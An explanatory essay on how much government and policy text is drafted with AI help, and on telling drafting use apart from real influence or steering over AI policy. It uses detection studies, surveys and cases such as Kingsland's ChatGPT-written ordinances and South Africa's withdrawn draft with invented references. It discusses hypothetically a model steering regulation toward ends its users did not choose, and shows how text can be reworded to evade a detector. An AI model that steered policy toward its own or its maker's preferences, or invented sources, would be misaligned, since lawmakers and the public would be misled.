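# Why widespread AI drafting help is not evidence that AI influences AI policy

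## How much policy text is written with AI help

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing and sell access to them mainly through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Since ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, officials, legislators and lobbyists have begun using chatbots for the writing that takes up much of their workday. Some of that writing is AI policy, meaning the laws, regulations, official guidance and formal positions on how people may build, use and control AI systems.

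Drafting help means any use of a language model in producing a text, from correcting grammar to writing the whole draft. The *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy*, a set of sample rules for offices in the US Congress, recommends chatbots both for making prose clearer and for producing the first version of a newsletter. A Republican aide in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) writes appropriations amendments with Copilot. A state legislator interviewed by The Economist (2026) runs the first draft of a bill through Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and asks for what he calls a "constitutional stress test". Aides also commonly give a chatbot rough notes and have it turn them into paragraphs.

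The share of AI-written text in a policy document depends on when it is measured, because most policy texts are drafted and revised by several people. A bill in the US House of Representatives often starts with an aide or an outside group, then goes to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn proposals into statutory language. It then goes to a committee, to votes in both chambers and to the president for signature. The office prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, but members introduced only 10,564. Regulations go through an agency's specialists and lawyers, and usually through public comment. Anyone involved in these steps can use a model or rewrite what a model produced for someone earlier.

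Estimates of how much policy text is written with AI help vary by method, and surveys of the people who write the texts give much higher figures than software that examines the finished texts. Counts of AI-written official text have climbed since 2023, which raises the concern that AI systems might come to shape the rules that govern them by supplying words and arguments to the people who write those rules. The firms selling the models also lobby the legislators who use them, which adds to the concern. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and Anthropic spent nearly $1.6 million. But AI use alone doesn't show influence, because a minister can have a chatbot correct her grammar without it changing her decision.

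### How a detector works, and how it errs

A detector is software that estimates from wording whether a language model wrote all or part of a text. People are poor at judging this by eye, and in several experiments readers did little better than chance. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) describe a detector simple enough to follow by hand in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*. They took 1,400 British and 1,400 Swedish parliamentary texts from 2014 to 2020, before ordinary offices had chatbots. A Gemini model summarized each text, and then, in a fresh session, a model wrote a full text from the summary alone. For the British set, Gemini wrote half of the machine versions and an OpenAI model wrote the other half. This produced two sets of texts on the same subjects, one in human wording and one in machine wording.

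Their program splits both piles into paragraphs, counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and gives each a weight. The weight starts at

w = (c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀)

where c₁ is the number of times the word or pair occurs in the machine pile and c₀ the number of times it occurs in the human pile. A phrase that occurs thirty times in machine paragraphs and ten times in human ones starts at +0.5; a phrase that occurs only in human ones starts at −1. Repeated passes over the training texts then adjust the weights to reduce mistakes. To classify a new text, the program adds up the weights of everything in it, plus a constant, and labels the text machine-written if the sum is zero or more.

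No single word determines whether a passage is classified as machine-written. "United Kingdom" raises the score and "UK" lowers it, because the models tend to use the full name. But when Suvanto and colleagues replaced "United Kingdom" with "UK" in one machine-written sample, the score fell only from 13.6 to 8.8. Swapping in a handful of synonyms as well brought it to 2.94, still above the threshold of zero. The score fell just below zero only after they asked Gemini itself to make the passage more human, which also made it much shorter.

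A detector can wrongly flag human text (a false positive) or miss machine text. On paragraphs that the program had not seen in training, accuracy was 95.0% for English and 97.2% for Swedish, with false positive rates of 6.2% and 4.3%. If errors were independent, an English statement with ten human-written paragraphs would have a 47% chance of at least one false positive. So for real documents, Suvanto and colleagues discarded paragraphs of fewer than 30 words and verdicts with scores close to zero, keeping only verdicts in a range where the program had been right at least 98% of the time. This left no paragraph to judge in 3.7% of the British texts and 2.1% of the Swedish ones.

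A detector's error rates on a laboratory test set may not hold for policy documents, but texts written before language models were in common use can provide a better estimate of its false positive rate. Almost nobody in a parliamentary office had a usable language model in 2021, so nearly all the text a detector flags from that year is flagged in error. The share it flags therefore approximates its false positive rate on the same kind of document, by the same kind of author. Applying that rate to later texts assumes that human writing in the genre has not become more like machine writing since then, whether through new staff, new subjects or people picking up phrases from chatbots.

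### Two parliaments

Suvanto and colleagues ran the detector on 4,209 written statements from the UK Parliament, dated January 2021 to the end of April 2026, and 13,565 motions from the Swedish Riksdag, dated autumn 2021 to mid-April 2026. Ministers use written statements to announce decisions without a speech, and motions are proposals by members of the Riksdag. The researchers scored each text once as a whole and once paragraph by paragraph. In the paragraph-by-paragraph scoring, they counted a text as flagged if the detector flagged at least one paragraph.

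| UK period | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged | Swedish session | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
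| 2026 (to April) | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.47% | 9.43% |

The British figure of 15.45% includes false alarms, and the 2021 row allows a correction. Let p be the true share of statements that contain a machine-written paragraph, b the false positive rate, and d the share of such statements that the detector catches. The flagged share f is the sum of real catches and false alarms:

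f = p × d + (1 − p) × b, and so p = (f − b) / (d − b).

If the detector misses nothing, d is 1 and the result is (0.1545 − 0.0235) / (1 − 0.0235), or about 13.4%. The same calculation gives about 8.5% for Sweden.

The 13.4% estimate depends little on the choice of baseline year. ChatGPT did not exist for the first eleven months of 2022, yet the flagged share that year was 3.51%, not 2.35%. With fewer than a thousand statements a year, the difference may be chance, and using 3.51% as the false positive rate lowers the estimate only to 12.4%. The governing party changed in July 2024, and new ministers bring new prose habits, but the steep part of the rise came in 2026, when the same party was still in office. The estimate could change much more with a different value of d, the share of affected statements that the detector catches. The published accuracy and false positive rates together imply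 that the English detector missed only 3% to 4% of machine-written test paragraphs, but those paragraphs were unedited model output. If officials rework the text they get from a model, so that the detector catches only half of the affected statements, the true share is 27%. For half of all British statements to contain a machine-written paragraph, the detector would have to miss about 71% of those statements.

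In Britain, the number of statements flagged as a whole is about a seventh of the number flagged for a paragraph, while in Sweden it is more than two thirds. British officials may be inserting machine-written passages into documents that several people have worked on, while Swedish members, who can file a motion under their own names, may more often use a complete machine-written draft. This is a guess, though it fits what one would expect of a ministry and a backbencher. Suvanto and colleagues warn against close comparison between the countries because generated text is not equally detectable in the two languages and only one model supplied the Swedish training texts.

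The researchers also searched the texts for "ChatGPT", "Copilot", "language model" and similar terms, checked the hits by hand, and found no disclosure of AI use in either country. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the association of national parliaments, recommends labels on AI-assisted documents, but its guidelines are not binding. The texts cover every subject of government, from whaling to pensions, so the figures describe drafting habits in two parliaments and provide little direct evidence about AI policy.

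### Washington and Beijing

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, collected documents closer to the subject. Their sample has 3,068 documents from ten series published by government bodies and official outlets in the United States and China. They compared 2021 with 2024, 2025 and 2026 up to 25 April. For four of the series, they kept only documents that mention artificial intelligence or related terms. They used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a document into windows, classifies each window and returns the fraction of the document that it attributes to a model. The scores below are averages of that fraction, so a score of 10% may mean that one document in ten is entirely machine-written or that a tenth of every document is.

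In 2021 all ten series scored near zero. By 2026 four of the ten had a statistically significant signal, meaning one larger than chance would readily produce. The American series averaged 5% (with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 11%) and the Chinese series 7% (2% to 12%). The highest American scores came from two publications that don't make AI policy: *Military Review*, an army journal of essays on doctrine, at 10%, and the news pages of the defence research agency DARPA, at 8%, though DARPA's interval reaches down to zero. The two American series closest to AI policy had no signal. These were news releases from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and AI-related documents in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices.

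The two blanks deserve different weight because the White House office contributed only five documents for 2026, while the Federal Register contributed 86. If Pangram attributed none of the five to a model, the true share of machine-written releases could still be as high as 45%, since a share that high would produce five clean documents one time in twenty. By the same standard, finding none among the 86 would rule out any share above about 3.4%. That bound assumes that Pangram detects machine-written text when it is present, and Atkinson and O'Bryan cut long documents at 50,000 characters, which affected 123 of their 386 Federal Register texts over the four years.

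China looks different. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes many of the country's rules for generative AI, scored 13% (7% to 19%), and the Ministry of Science and Technology scored 11% (2% to 21%). If AI-written wording is appearing anywhere close to AI rulemaking, it is at these agencies, and this result is the best single piece of evidence in the detection literature for the worry that AI influences AI policy. But the Cyberspace Administration's series combines eleven channels of its website, mixing binding rules with news items and commentary. Atkinson and O'Bryan drew one document at random from its high scorers for 2026. It scored 100%, and it is an essay praising guidelines on digital services for foreign visitors that eleven agencies had already issued. One document can't represent the whole series, but it shows that a regulator's score can rise even if AI wrote none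 of its regulations.

Atkinson and O'Bryan call the work a pilot and give substantial caveats. Detectors fail on paraphrased text and unfamiliar genres. There are few independent checks of Pangram on Chinese, the language of the series with the highest scores. Detected help may reflect AI use by the people who produce a bureaucracy's documents more than use by senior officials, which is of most interest. Atkinson and O'Bryan write that changes in the scores would not justify strong conclusions on their own, and propose using them to choose which sources to examine more closely. Pangram paid for part of the research, alongside a grant from BlueDot Impact, and has an interest in a study that shows its product is useful for monitoring states. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite outside evaluations that rate Pangram the best commercial detector, which is a fair reason to choose it but does not remove the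 company's interest in the results.

### The longer record in press releases

The rise began before it shows up much in either of these studies. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated what proportion of machine-modified sentences, mixed with human ones, would best reproduce the word frequencies of the whole collection. This method does not classify individual documents. The estimated proportion rose from 3.1% in the first quarter of 2023 to 10.1% in the third, then more slowly to 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024.

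Liang and colleagues suggest reading their estimates as a lower bound, because the method cannot reliably detect machine text that people have heavily edited. In their own validation, however, the method overestimated the share of machine text. On UN releases from before ChatGPT, mixed with known amounts of machine text, it estimated 2.5% when the true share was zero and 13.1% when it was 10%. Correcting for that error, an estimate of 13.7% corresponds to roughly 10.6%. They acknowledge that the levelling-off after 2023 is also ambiguous. The people inclined to use chatbots may already have been using them, or text from newer models may have become harder to tell from human writing.

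Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, used a cruder measure for the US Congress. The study counted em dashes without spaces around them in 146,239 press releases from 480 congressional offices. Chatbots use this mark often, but it is rare in American press writing, where the standard style guide calls for spaces around a dash. Its frequency stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 per thousand characters from 2021 to 2024, then jumped to 0.217 in 2025. The share of releases with at least one such dash rose from about 13% to 24.8%. Turnover alone does not explain the increase, because the 224 offices present in every year nearly doubled their own use between 2024 and 2025.

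Some people like dashes and some chatbot users delete every one, so a dash doesn't reliably show whether a text was written with AI, and Czuma doesn't claim that it does. January 2025 also brought a new Congress and a new administration, and possibly changes in tone and junior staff, although Democratic and Republican offices increased their use of dashes by about the same factor. The study also failed a preregistered test, which allowed a dash from the standard header to survive the cleaning in at most 2% of releases. The actual figure was about 5%. Czuma therefore labels the link with language models exploratory, although later checks suggest that the leftover dashes did not create the trend. The timing is consistent with the parliamentary figures, where most of the growth also came late.

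### What people in government report

Surveys give much higher figures. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 44% of American state legislative staff used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier, as The Economist reports. Forty members of Ohio's legislature answered a newsletter's anonymous poll in March 2026, and most of them use AI as legislators, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Forty replies from a 132-seat legislature are few, and members who like the technology may have been more willing to answer. At the federal level, Hawkins's *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a survey of 2,060 policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, in which 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That question is about where opinions come from, not who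 drafts the text, but it is closer to influence than any count of documents.

Evidence on civil servants is thinner. According to Smart Cities Dive, 82% of the chief information officers of US states said in a 2025 survey that their employees use generative AI in daily work, up from 53% in 2024. These figures are shares of officers, so they don't show how many employees use AI. An officer could truthfully answer yes if only a few dozen employees out of thousands did.

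Congress has no public count of how much of its text is written with AI help. The Washington Examiner reports that House administrators are not allowed to disclose which offices use ChatGPT. Some offices have embraced it and others forbid it. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half are in use. House rules allow staff to draft with a chatbot but not to finalise legislation with one. Most of the staff interviewed by The Washington Post (in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer) said they did not know the rules. The best-known slip came in the summer of 2026, when the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed a summary of a defence amendment with the chatbot's time stamp and the words "Claude responded" still in it. Luna said that most staff use AI, and that it had written the summary but not the amendment.

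Governments have also set up their own programmes, most of which use the model for work that supports the legal text rather than for writing it. Stokel-Walker (2026) describes several in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* The British government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes. The sorting took about two hours, and experts spent 22 hours checking it. The Italian Senate groups similar amendments by machine so that staff can compare them. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is giving staff an internal chatbot and easier access to commercial ones. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, has tested using a model to write first drafts of the explanatory notes that accompany each clause.

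American plans would bring AI closer to the text of the rules themselves. Stokel-Walker cites a report by the news organisation ProPublica that federal officials intend to use Gemini to speed up deregulation. Daniel Cohen, a lawyer at the Department of Transportation, said that this would include drafting the supporting text for new rules. That text appears in the Federal Register, so if the plan goes ahead, a series like Atkinson and O'Bryan's should show the AI use, at least if it covered more than AI-related documents. In Congress, the Republican Study Committee, a conservative group in the House, built a tool to generate legislation that complies with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits what a budget bill may contain. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the group used the tool to help prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion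 in spending and tax cuts.

Poor results have dampened some of the enthusiasm for AI drafting. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reports on a test of AI-written bill summaries by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs Congress on legislation. Its director testified in June 2026 that fewer than 3% of the results met its standards. The House Office of Legislative Counsel told Congress in March that it expected AI to add to its workload. A person who has advised the office said that its lawyers spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than they would writing them from scratch.

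### Why the detected share is lower

The detection studies don't support calling AI-written policy text ubiquitous. In the highest British figure, about 85% of statements have no flagged paragraph, and the highest average for any American series is a tenth. Most staff may still use AI, because surveys measure how many people use it, while detectors estimate how much of the text it wrote. If 44% of a legislature's staff each had a model write a tenth of what they produce, and all staff produced equal amounts, 4.4% of the total text would be machine-written.

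Much AI use never reaches a published document. One House member's office has ChatGPT write briefing memos from a database of bills and constituents' letters, according to Quartz. A subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to ask them. Studies that run AI detectors on published text miss the memos, and a question read aloud appears in the transcript as the member's own speech.

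Light AI help is hard to detect even in published text. Suvanto and colleagues trained their detector on complete drafts that a model had written from a short summary, the heaviest kind of drafting help. The detector counts only words and word pairs, and a statement that an official wrote and a chatbot proofread keeps most of the official's own. An official who rewrites a machine draft sentence by sentence replaces most of the machine's wording. A user who asks a chatbot which definition to adopt and then writes the provision herself leaves no machine wording, though this use may affect what the law requires more than the others do.

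Editing by other people removes still more of the AI's wording. The Next Web cites a Politico finding that no bill voted on in either chamber has turned out to be written entirely by AI; the AI-drafted bills it describes are those arriving at the Office of Legislative Counsel. Lawyers there look for wrong citations, confusion between a tax credit and a grant, and faulty definitions, such as one that limits "state" to the fifty states and so excludes Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. They may rewrite every sentence of a draft while keeping the programme it creates, in which case an AI detector run on the bill as introduced would be scoring the lawyers' prose.

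## Use, influence and steering told apart

Two invented bills show how far wording and policy can separate, in both directions.

Suppose a state legislator wants the developers of the largest AI models to report serious accidents to a state office within 72 hours. She writes six pages of instructions specifying which companies must report, what counts as an accident, how large the fine is and which universities are exempt. A chatbot turns the instructions into a bill, and she checks the draft against them line by line. Although the chatbot wrote every sentence and a good detector would flag the whole text, the bill requires exactly what it would have required if a staff lawyer had drafted it from the same instructions.

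A colleague of hers writes his own bill, intending to cover every developer. Just before finishing, he asks a chatbot how such laws usually decide which companies to cover, and the answer includes a recommended threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. He finds the threshold sensible and adds it in his own words. A detector finds no AI-written text in his bill, but the new clause exempts most AI companies in the state from the duty, and it would not be there without the chatbot's answer. Ranking the two bills by their share of AI-written text would therefore put them in the wrong order for AI influence.

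### The definitions

Use means drafting help of any kind, so both bills qualify, the second because of a single question.

Influence, directional influence and steering all depend on a text's position, which is the request or decision it contains, scored on a stated policy scale. The text's wording doesn't affect the score. One scale for AI policy might run from −2, for a text that would remove most of AI developers' current duties, to +2, for a text that would add heavy new ones, with 0 for no change. Another might measure how much power a text gives to a regulator. The same bill could score high on one scale and zero on the other, so anyone who claims influence has to name the scale.

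The counterfactual is the position the same people would have reached without the AI system. They would still have had search engines, colleagues, lobbyists' drafts and the laws of other states, so the right comparison is rarely with no draft at all. If they would have written nothing, the counterfactual is that the law stays as it is.

For text number i, let yᵢ be the actual position and zᵢ the counterfactual. The influence of the AI system on that text is

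dᵢ = yᵢ − zᵢ

and there is influence whenever dᵢ is not zero, whatever its sign and whoever wanted the change. Over n texts the average is

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Directional influence means that D differs from zero by more than chance would produce, so positions across many texts move the same way. Steering is directional influence towards an end that the people who asked for the texts did not set. An "end" here is a place on the scale, whether or not anyone intended it. A company might train its model to favour light regulation, or the model might pick up that preference by accident from its training data. Either would be steering if it moved the bills of people who had asked for something else.

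Four invented groups of 100 legislators, each writing one AI bill, show how each of these can occur without the next.

| What the legislators ask a chatbot to do | Change in the bills' scores | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write up detailed instructions | 0 in all 100 | 0 | Use only |
| Fill in fines that they left blank | +1 in 50, −1 in 50 | 0 | Influence without direction |
| Close loopholes, because they want strict rules | +1 in 80, 0 in 20 | +0.8 | Directional influence without steering |
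| Correct the grammar | −1 in 30, 0 in 70 | −0.3 | Steering |

When the chatbot fills in the fines, it changes every bill, and some companies pay more than they otherwise would, but AI policy as a whole does not shift. The legislators who want strict rules get stricter bills than they could have written alone, but they chose that direction. The bills of the grammar-checking group shift less on average, but that group has a much better reason to complain because it did not choose the shift.

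A single law can show use and influence, but not steering, because a consistent direction exists only across many texts. The definition of steering is also hardest to apply when the user gives the model almost no goal. Real prompts are often as short as "write an AI bill", which leaves nearly everything open to any consistent leaning in the model.

### Politicians who chose the aim

On 26 January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a House resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written. He published the prompt in his office's press release, *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The prompt addressed the chatbot as Lieu and continued: "Write a comprehensive congressional resolution generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI." Spectrum News' *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding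 of AI* (2023) reports that neither Lieu nor his staff wrote the text, so use was close to total.

Lieu had settled on his position before he used ChatGPT. Three days earlier, he had called for AI regulation in a New York Times essay, citing self-driving vehicles and facial recognition (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023). Without ChatGPT, an aide would presumably have written the resolution, and Lieu told Spectrum News that ChatGPT's version looked like any other on the subject. The two versions would probably have called for the same amount of regulation.

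ChatGPT may still have influenced some of the details. The prompt contains nothing about what Congress should want from AI, while the resolution asks for AI that is "safe, ethical" and respectful of rights and privacy. An aide who had read the essay might have named vehicles and facial recognition instead. Without ChatGPT, there might also have been an essay and no resolution, because much of the interest was in the stunt. Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023) covered the resolution alongside a speech that another House Democrat had produced with ChatGPT the same week.

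A Brazilian ordinance on water meters is better evidence of influence, though it has nothing to do with AI policy. In November 2023 the Porto Alegre city council passed a bill that councillor Ramiro Rosário had obtained from ChatGPT. He presented it to his colleagues unchanged and didn't tell them where it came from (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023, *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*). His constituents had wanted a law to stop the city charging them to replace stolen meters, and he asked ChatGPT only for that. According to Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT*, the chatbot's draft added a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a stolen meter and exempted the owner from water bills if the city missed it.

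Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the vote was unanimous. Rosário and his constituents chose the aim, and ChatGPT added terms that nobody had requested. A human drafter might well have added a deadline too, since a duty without one is hard to enforce. The exemption from paying bills is less routine. If Rosário would not have thought of it, the chatbot influenced the bill in the sense defined above, and that influence concerned how much the city owes victims of theft.

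### One city manager's chat history

Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, has a much fuller record. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions used to make laws. Some refused and a handful sent screenshots. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, provided the complete history of his free ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Readers can compare his prompts with the chatbot's answers and with the laws the council passed.

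One of those texts is a policy under Title VI, the federal law against discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. In November 2025 Spell typed "Write a Title VI policy for the City of Kingsland", and the council adopted the result 4–0 four days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), which summarises Hsieh's findings, reports that only the contact details had changed and that nobody had told the council a chatbot wrote the policy. This is about as extreme as AI use in drafting can be.

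Without ChatGPT, Kingsland would probably have copied a standard template and adopted it just as quickly, so the chatbot's influence was probably small. Federal law fixes much of what such a policy contains, and templates are easy to find. TxDOT, the Texas transportation department, publishes one for local bodies that receive federal money through it, with directions to edit it carefully and delete the instructions before publishing. The University of Tennessee's advisory service for cities has long offered another, in *Title VI compliance manual* (Norris, 2002), to help cities comply with the law so that they can receive disaster aid. These examples don't show which template a Georgia city would ordinarily use, but comparing that template with Kingsland's policy could confirm that ChatGPT had little influence.

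The city's water rules are a different case, although they came from the same account in much the same way. In October 2025 Spell wrote a one-sentence prompt about backflow, the flow of used water back into the public supply. ChatGPT offered him a "fully formatted ordinance", and he typed "yes" 40 seconds later. He also accepted its offers of a fee resolution and an implementation guide, and the council approved the package almost word for word two weeks later.

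Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, told Transformer that he had read the ordinance before the vote. But he did not recognise its $50 inspection fee, and he called the $25 annual fee for registering each device an error, because owners were supposed to pay it only once. Over ten years, an owner would pay $250 instead of $25. Gaddy knew what the city intended, so his account indicates what the ordinance would otherwise have said. When a difference between a law and what its makers wanted can be traced to a chatbot, as here, the chatbot has influenced the law.

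Spell told Transformer that "every single ordinance does get human review". Gaddy's review took place and the fees still went through, so a person having read a draft is weak evidence that a person chose what it says. Nothing suggests that ChatGPT is biased for or against plumbing fees. But if hundreds of cities asked it for backflow rules and most got the same annual fee without requesting one, that would meet the definition of steering, measured by what cities charge, even though nobody had planned it.

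Kingsland's data centre ordinance is the closest of these texts to AI policy, since data centres house the computers that train and run AI models. Spell had heard talk of a project and found rules proposed in DeKalb County. On 23 December 2025, he gave those rules to ChatGPT with the request that became Hsieh's headline. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March 2026, and one member praised whoever had put it together.

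ChatGPT wrote most of the words, but two of the strictest rules came from DeKalb's draft. These rules, listed by Tom's Hardware, required cooling systems to recirculate their water and limited noise at the property line to 65 decibels by day and 55 at night. A detector would have attributed them to a model, but much of the ordinance's strictness towards data centres came from DeKalb's drafters, and Spell chose to adopt it.

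Other provisions fitted Kingsland badly. The ordinance named a Heavy Industrial district, which the city's code reportedly does not have. It also let the city manager approve a different cooling system if an engineer certified that it saved as much water, although in Kingsland the planning commission or the council usually makes such decisions. This clause looks suspicious because it moves power to the official who typed the prompt, but whether it is evidence of AI influence depends on where it came from. If DeKalb's draft contained it, or Spell requested it, he would probably have ended up with it without a chatbot.

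Any influence did not last. A businessman sought to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres, and a local environmental group pointed out that the council had skipped the public hearing that Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. News4JAX's *‘We will be back’* (2026) reported that residents rallied and the city considered suspending the ordinance for 90 days. On 11 May the council instead repealed it and barred data centre applications for a year. Spell might still have skipped the hearing if he had adapted DeKalb's rules by hand.

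Coweta County, also in Georgia, offers better evidence of directional influence. Its staff began drafting data centre rules in May 2025, and representatives of several planned developments lobbied officials to weaken them. For *Behind Closed Doors, Georgia County Rewrote Data Center Rules* (2025), DeSmog obtained emails that show the property company Prologis seeking support through meetings and correspondence. The Coweta case has an early draft to compare with later ones, a record of contact, and a party with a clear interest in weaker rules. Kingsland's chat history supplies the first two, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's answers favoured or opposed data centres, and one ordinance could not establish a pattern in any case.

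Transformer views the record as a whole more darkly, as a real example of how AI can gradually erode human judgement in government. The change in Spell's habits is good support for this view. He went from a few sessions a week in 2024 to several on almost every weekday by the spring of 2025. After GPT-5 became his default model that August, he was often responding to the chatbot's offers rather than setting it tasks. The less he specified, the more of each position the model had to fill in, which makes influence more likely and would leave more room for steering. But the 1,974 sessions range from pregnant workers' rights to water pipes, and they include at most one law on AI policy that could be scored.

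### Bills that the House's lawyers must repair

Politico reported in August 2026 that congressional staff and outside groups are using chatbots to help draft bills that the House Office of Legislative Counsel struggles to repair. According to The Next Web, Politico's reporter interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. This is good evidence of use, although it comes largely from people who asked not to be named.

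A bill's position usually comes from the member's office or from the outside group that wants the bill. Such groups supplied Congress with draft bills long before chatbots existed, so in most cases the same proposal would have arrived without AI, as rough notes or a lobbyist's own draft.

Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* stresses that chatbots miss small details that matter. One such error is the definition of "state" that leaves out Washington, DC and tribal nations. If the sponsor meant to include them, the draft takes a different position on who is eligible than the sponsor would have reached with a lawyer. That difference counts as influence, but it disappears from the bill when the office corrects the definition, whether or not any machine wording remains.

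No one knows how many such errors survive. The office has hired many new lawyers, but its lawyers have less experience to help them catch errors: the average has fallen by 22% since the Congress of 2019–20, and 58% have served for less than a decade. Surviving errors would change what laws do, but there is little reason to expect them to favour one side in AI policy unless models tend to leave out the same kind of thing each time, such as penalties.

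AI drafting may also affect bills that nobody wrote with AI. Time spent repairing a chatbot's draft leaves less time for other proposals, which may reach the floor late or not at all. Comparing drafts with final texts would miss this effect, because the affected bills have no AI-written draft to compare.

### A formula that looked like a chatbot's answer

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world, at rates that differed by country. Within hours, people online asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for a simple way to set tariffs that would even out trade deficits, and received versions of the method the administration appeared to have used. Many concluded that officials had got the policy from a chatbot.

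The Office of the US Trade Representative published its formula. With the sign convention simplified, it is

t = (m − x) / (e × p × m)

where t is the tariff, m the value of US imports from a country and x the value of US exports to it. The number e is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%, and p is the fraction of a tariff that shows up in import prices. The office set e at 4 and p at 0.25. Their product is 1, so both drop out and the formula becomes the trade deficit divided by imports. The administration then roughly halved the result and applied a minimum of 10%. In 2024 the United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China and had a deficit of about $295 billion, which gives 67%, and the announced rate was 34%.

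The formula follows from the goal of balanced trade. A tariff of t raises import prices by p × t, and so cuts imports by e × p × t × m. Setting that cut equal to the deficit, m − x, and solving for t gives the published formula. An official and a chatbot that both started from that goal, and ignored everything else that affects trade, would probably reach the same formula without consulting each other. The people who tested the chatbots had also described the goal in their questions.

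The resemblance would be much stronger evidence if the official method had contained something arbitrary that only a chatbot was likely to produce, such as an invented source. Chat logs like Kingsland's would settle whether any official asked a chatbot. Without them, an official may have done so, and the influence could then have been substantial, because another method would have given many countries different rates. A chatbot did not give Trump the aim, though, since his hostility to trade deficits is decades older than ChatGPT.

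### South Africa's invented references

South Africa's draft national AI policy contained that kind of arbitrary detail. The communications department published the draft on 10 April 2026 for two months of public comment. On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it in a statement on X, which the law firm Fasken (2026) reproduces. The news site News24 had found that some of the academic sources in the draft's reference list did not exist. At least 10% of the references were fictitious, according to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm.

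Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes Malatsi calling unverified AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation". He is very likely right, because language models are known to produce well-formed references to articles that don't exist, and officials seldom invent references themselves. DLA Piper also takes the false references as a sign that AI tools generated the draft itself. That doesn't follow, because an official who wrote every proposal and then asked a chatbot for some supporting literature would have left the same false references.

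The proposals matter more than the bibliography. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the draft would have created a special insurance fund and several watchdogs, including a dedicated commission. To find out where these proposals came from, one could start with the AI policy framework that the same department issued in October 2024, which *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy* cites. A proposal that already appears in the framework did not come from a chatbot used in 2026. One that first appears in the withdrawn draft could have come from a model, but also from a consultant, a foreign law or a change of mind at the department.

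AI use almost certainly did change South African policy in one respect. A government notice of 12 June withdrew the entire draft, ITWeb reports. Otherwise, the department would have been reading comments on it. If the false references came from a chatbot, then the chatbot influenced AI policy by discrediting a plan for new regulators. But this was a single accident, so it isn't evidence that AI use pushes policy in any particular direction, though someone who looked only at the outcome might read it as a success for the AI industry.

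### People who steer through a model

A lobby can use a model to push policy in a direction the lobby has chosen. US agencies must usually invite public comment on proposed rules and respond to the significant points people raise. A trade association that opposes a rule on reporting AI accidents could have a model write 10,000 letters against the rule, each with a different voice and story, and submit them under the names of supporters who clicked a button.

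This has been technically possible for years. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, a much weaker forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted 1,001 of them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of all comments received, and then told the agency what he had done. Observers also expected AI-assisted lobbying, according to a Brennan Center report on AI in Congress.

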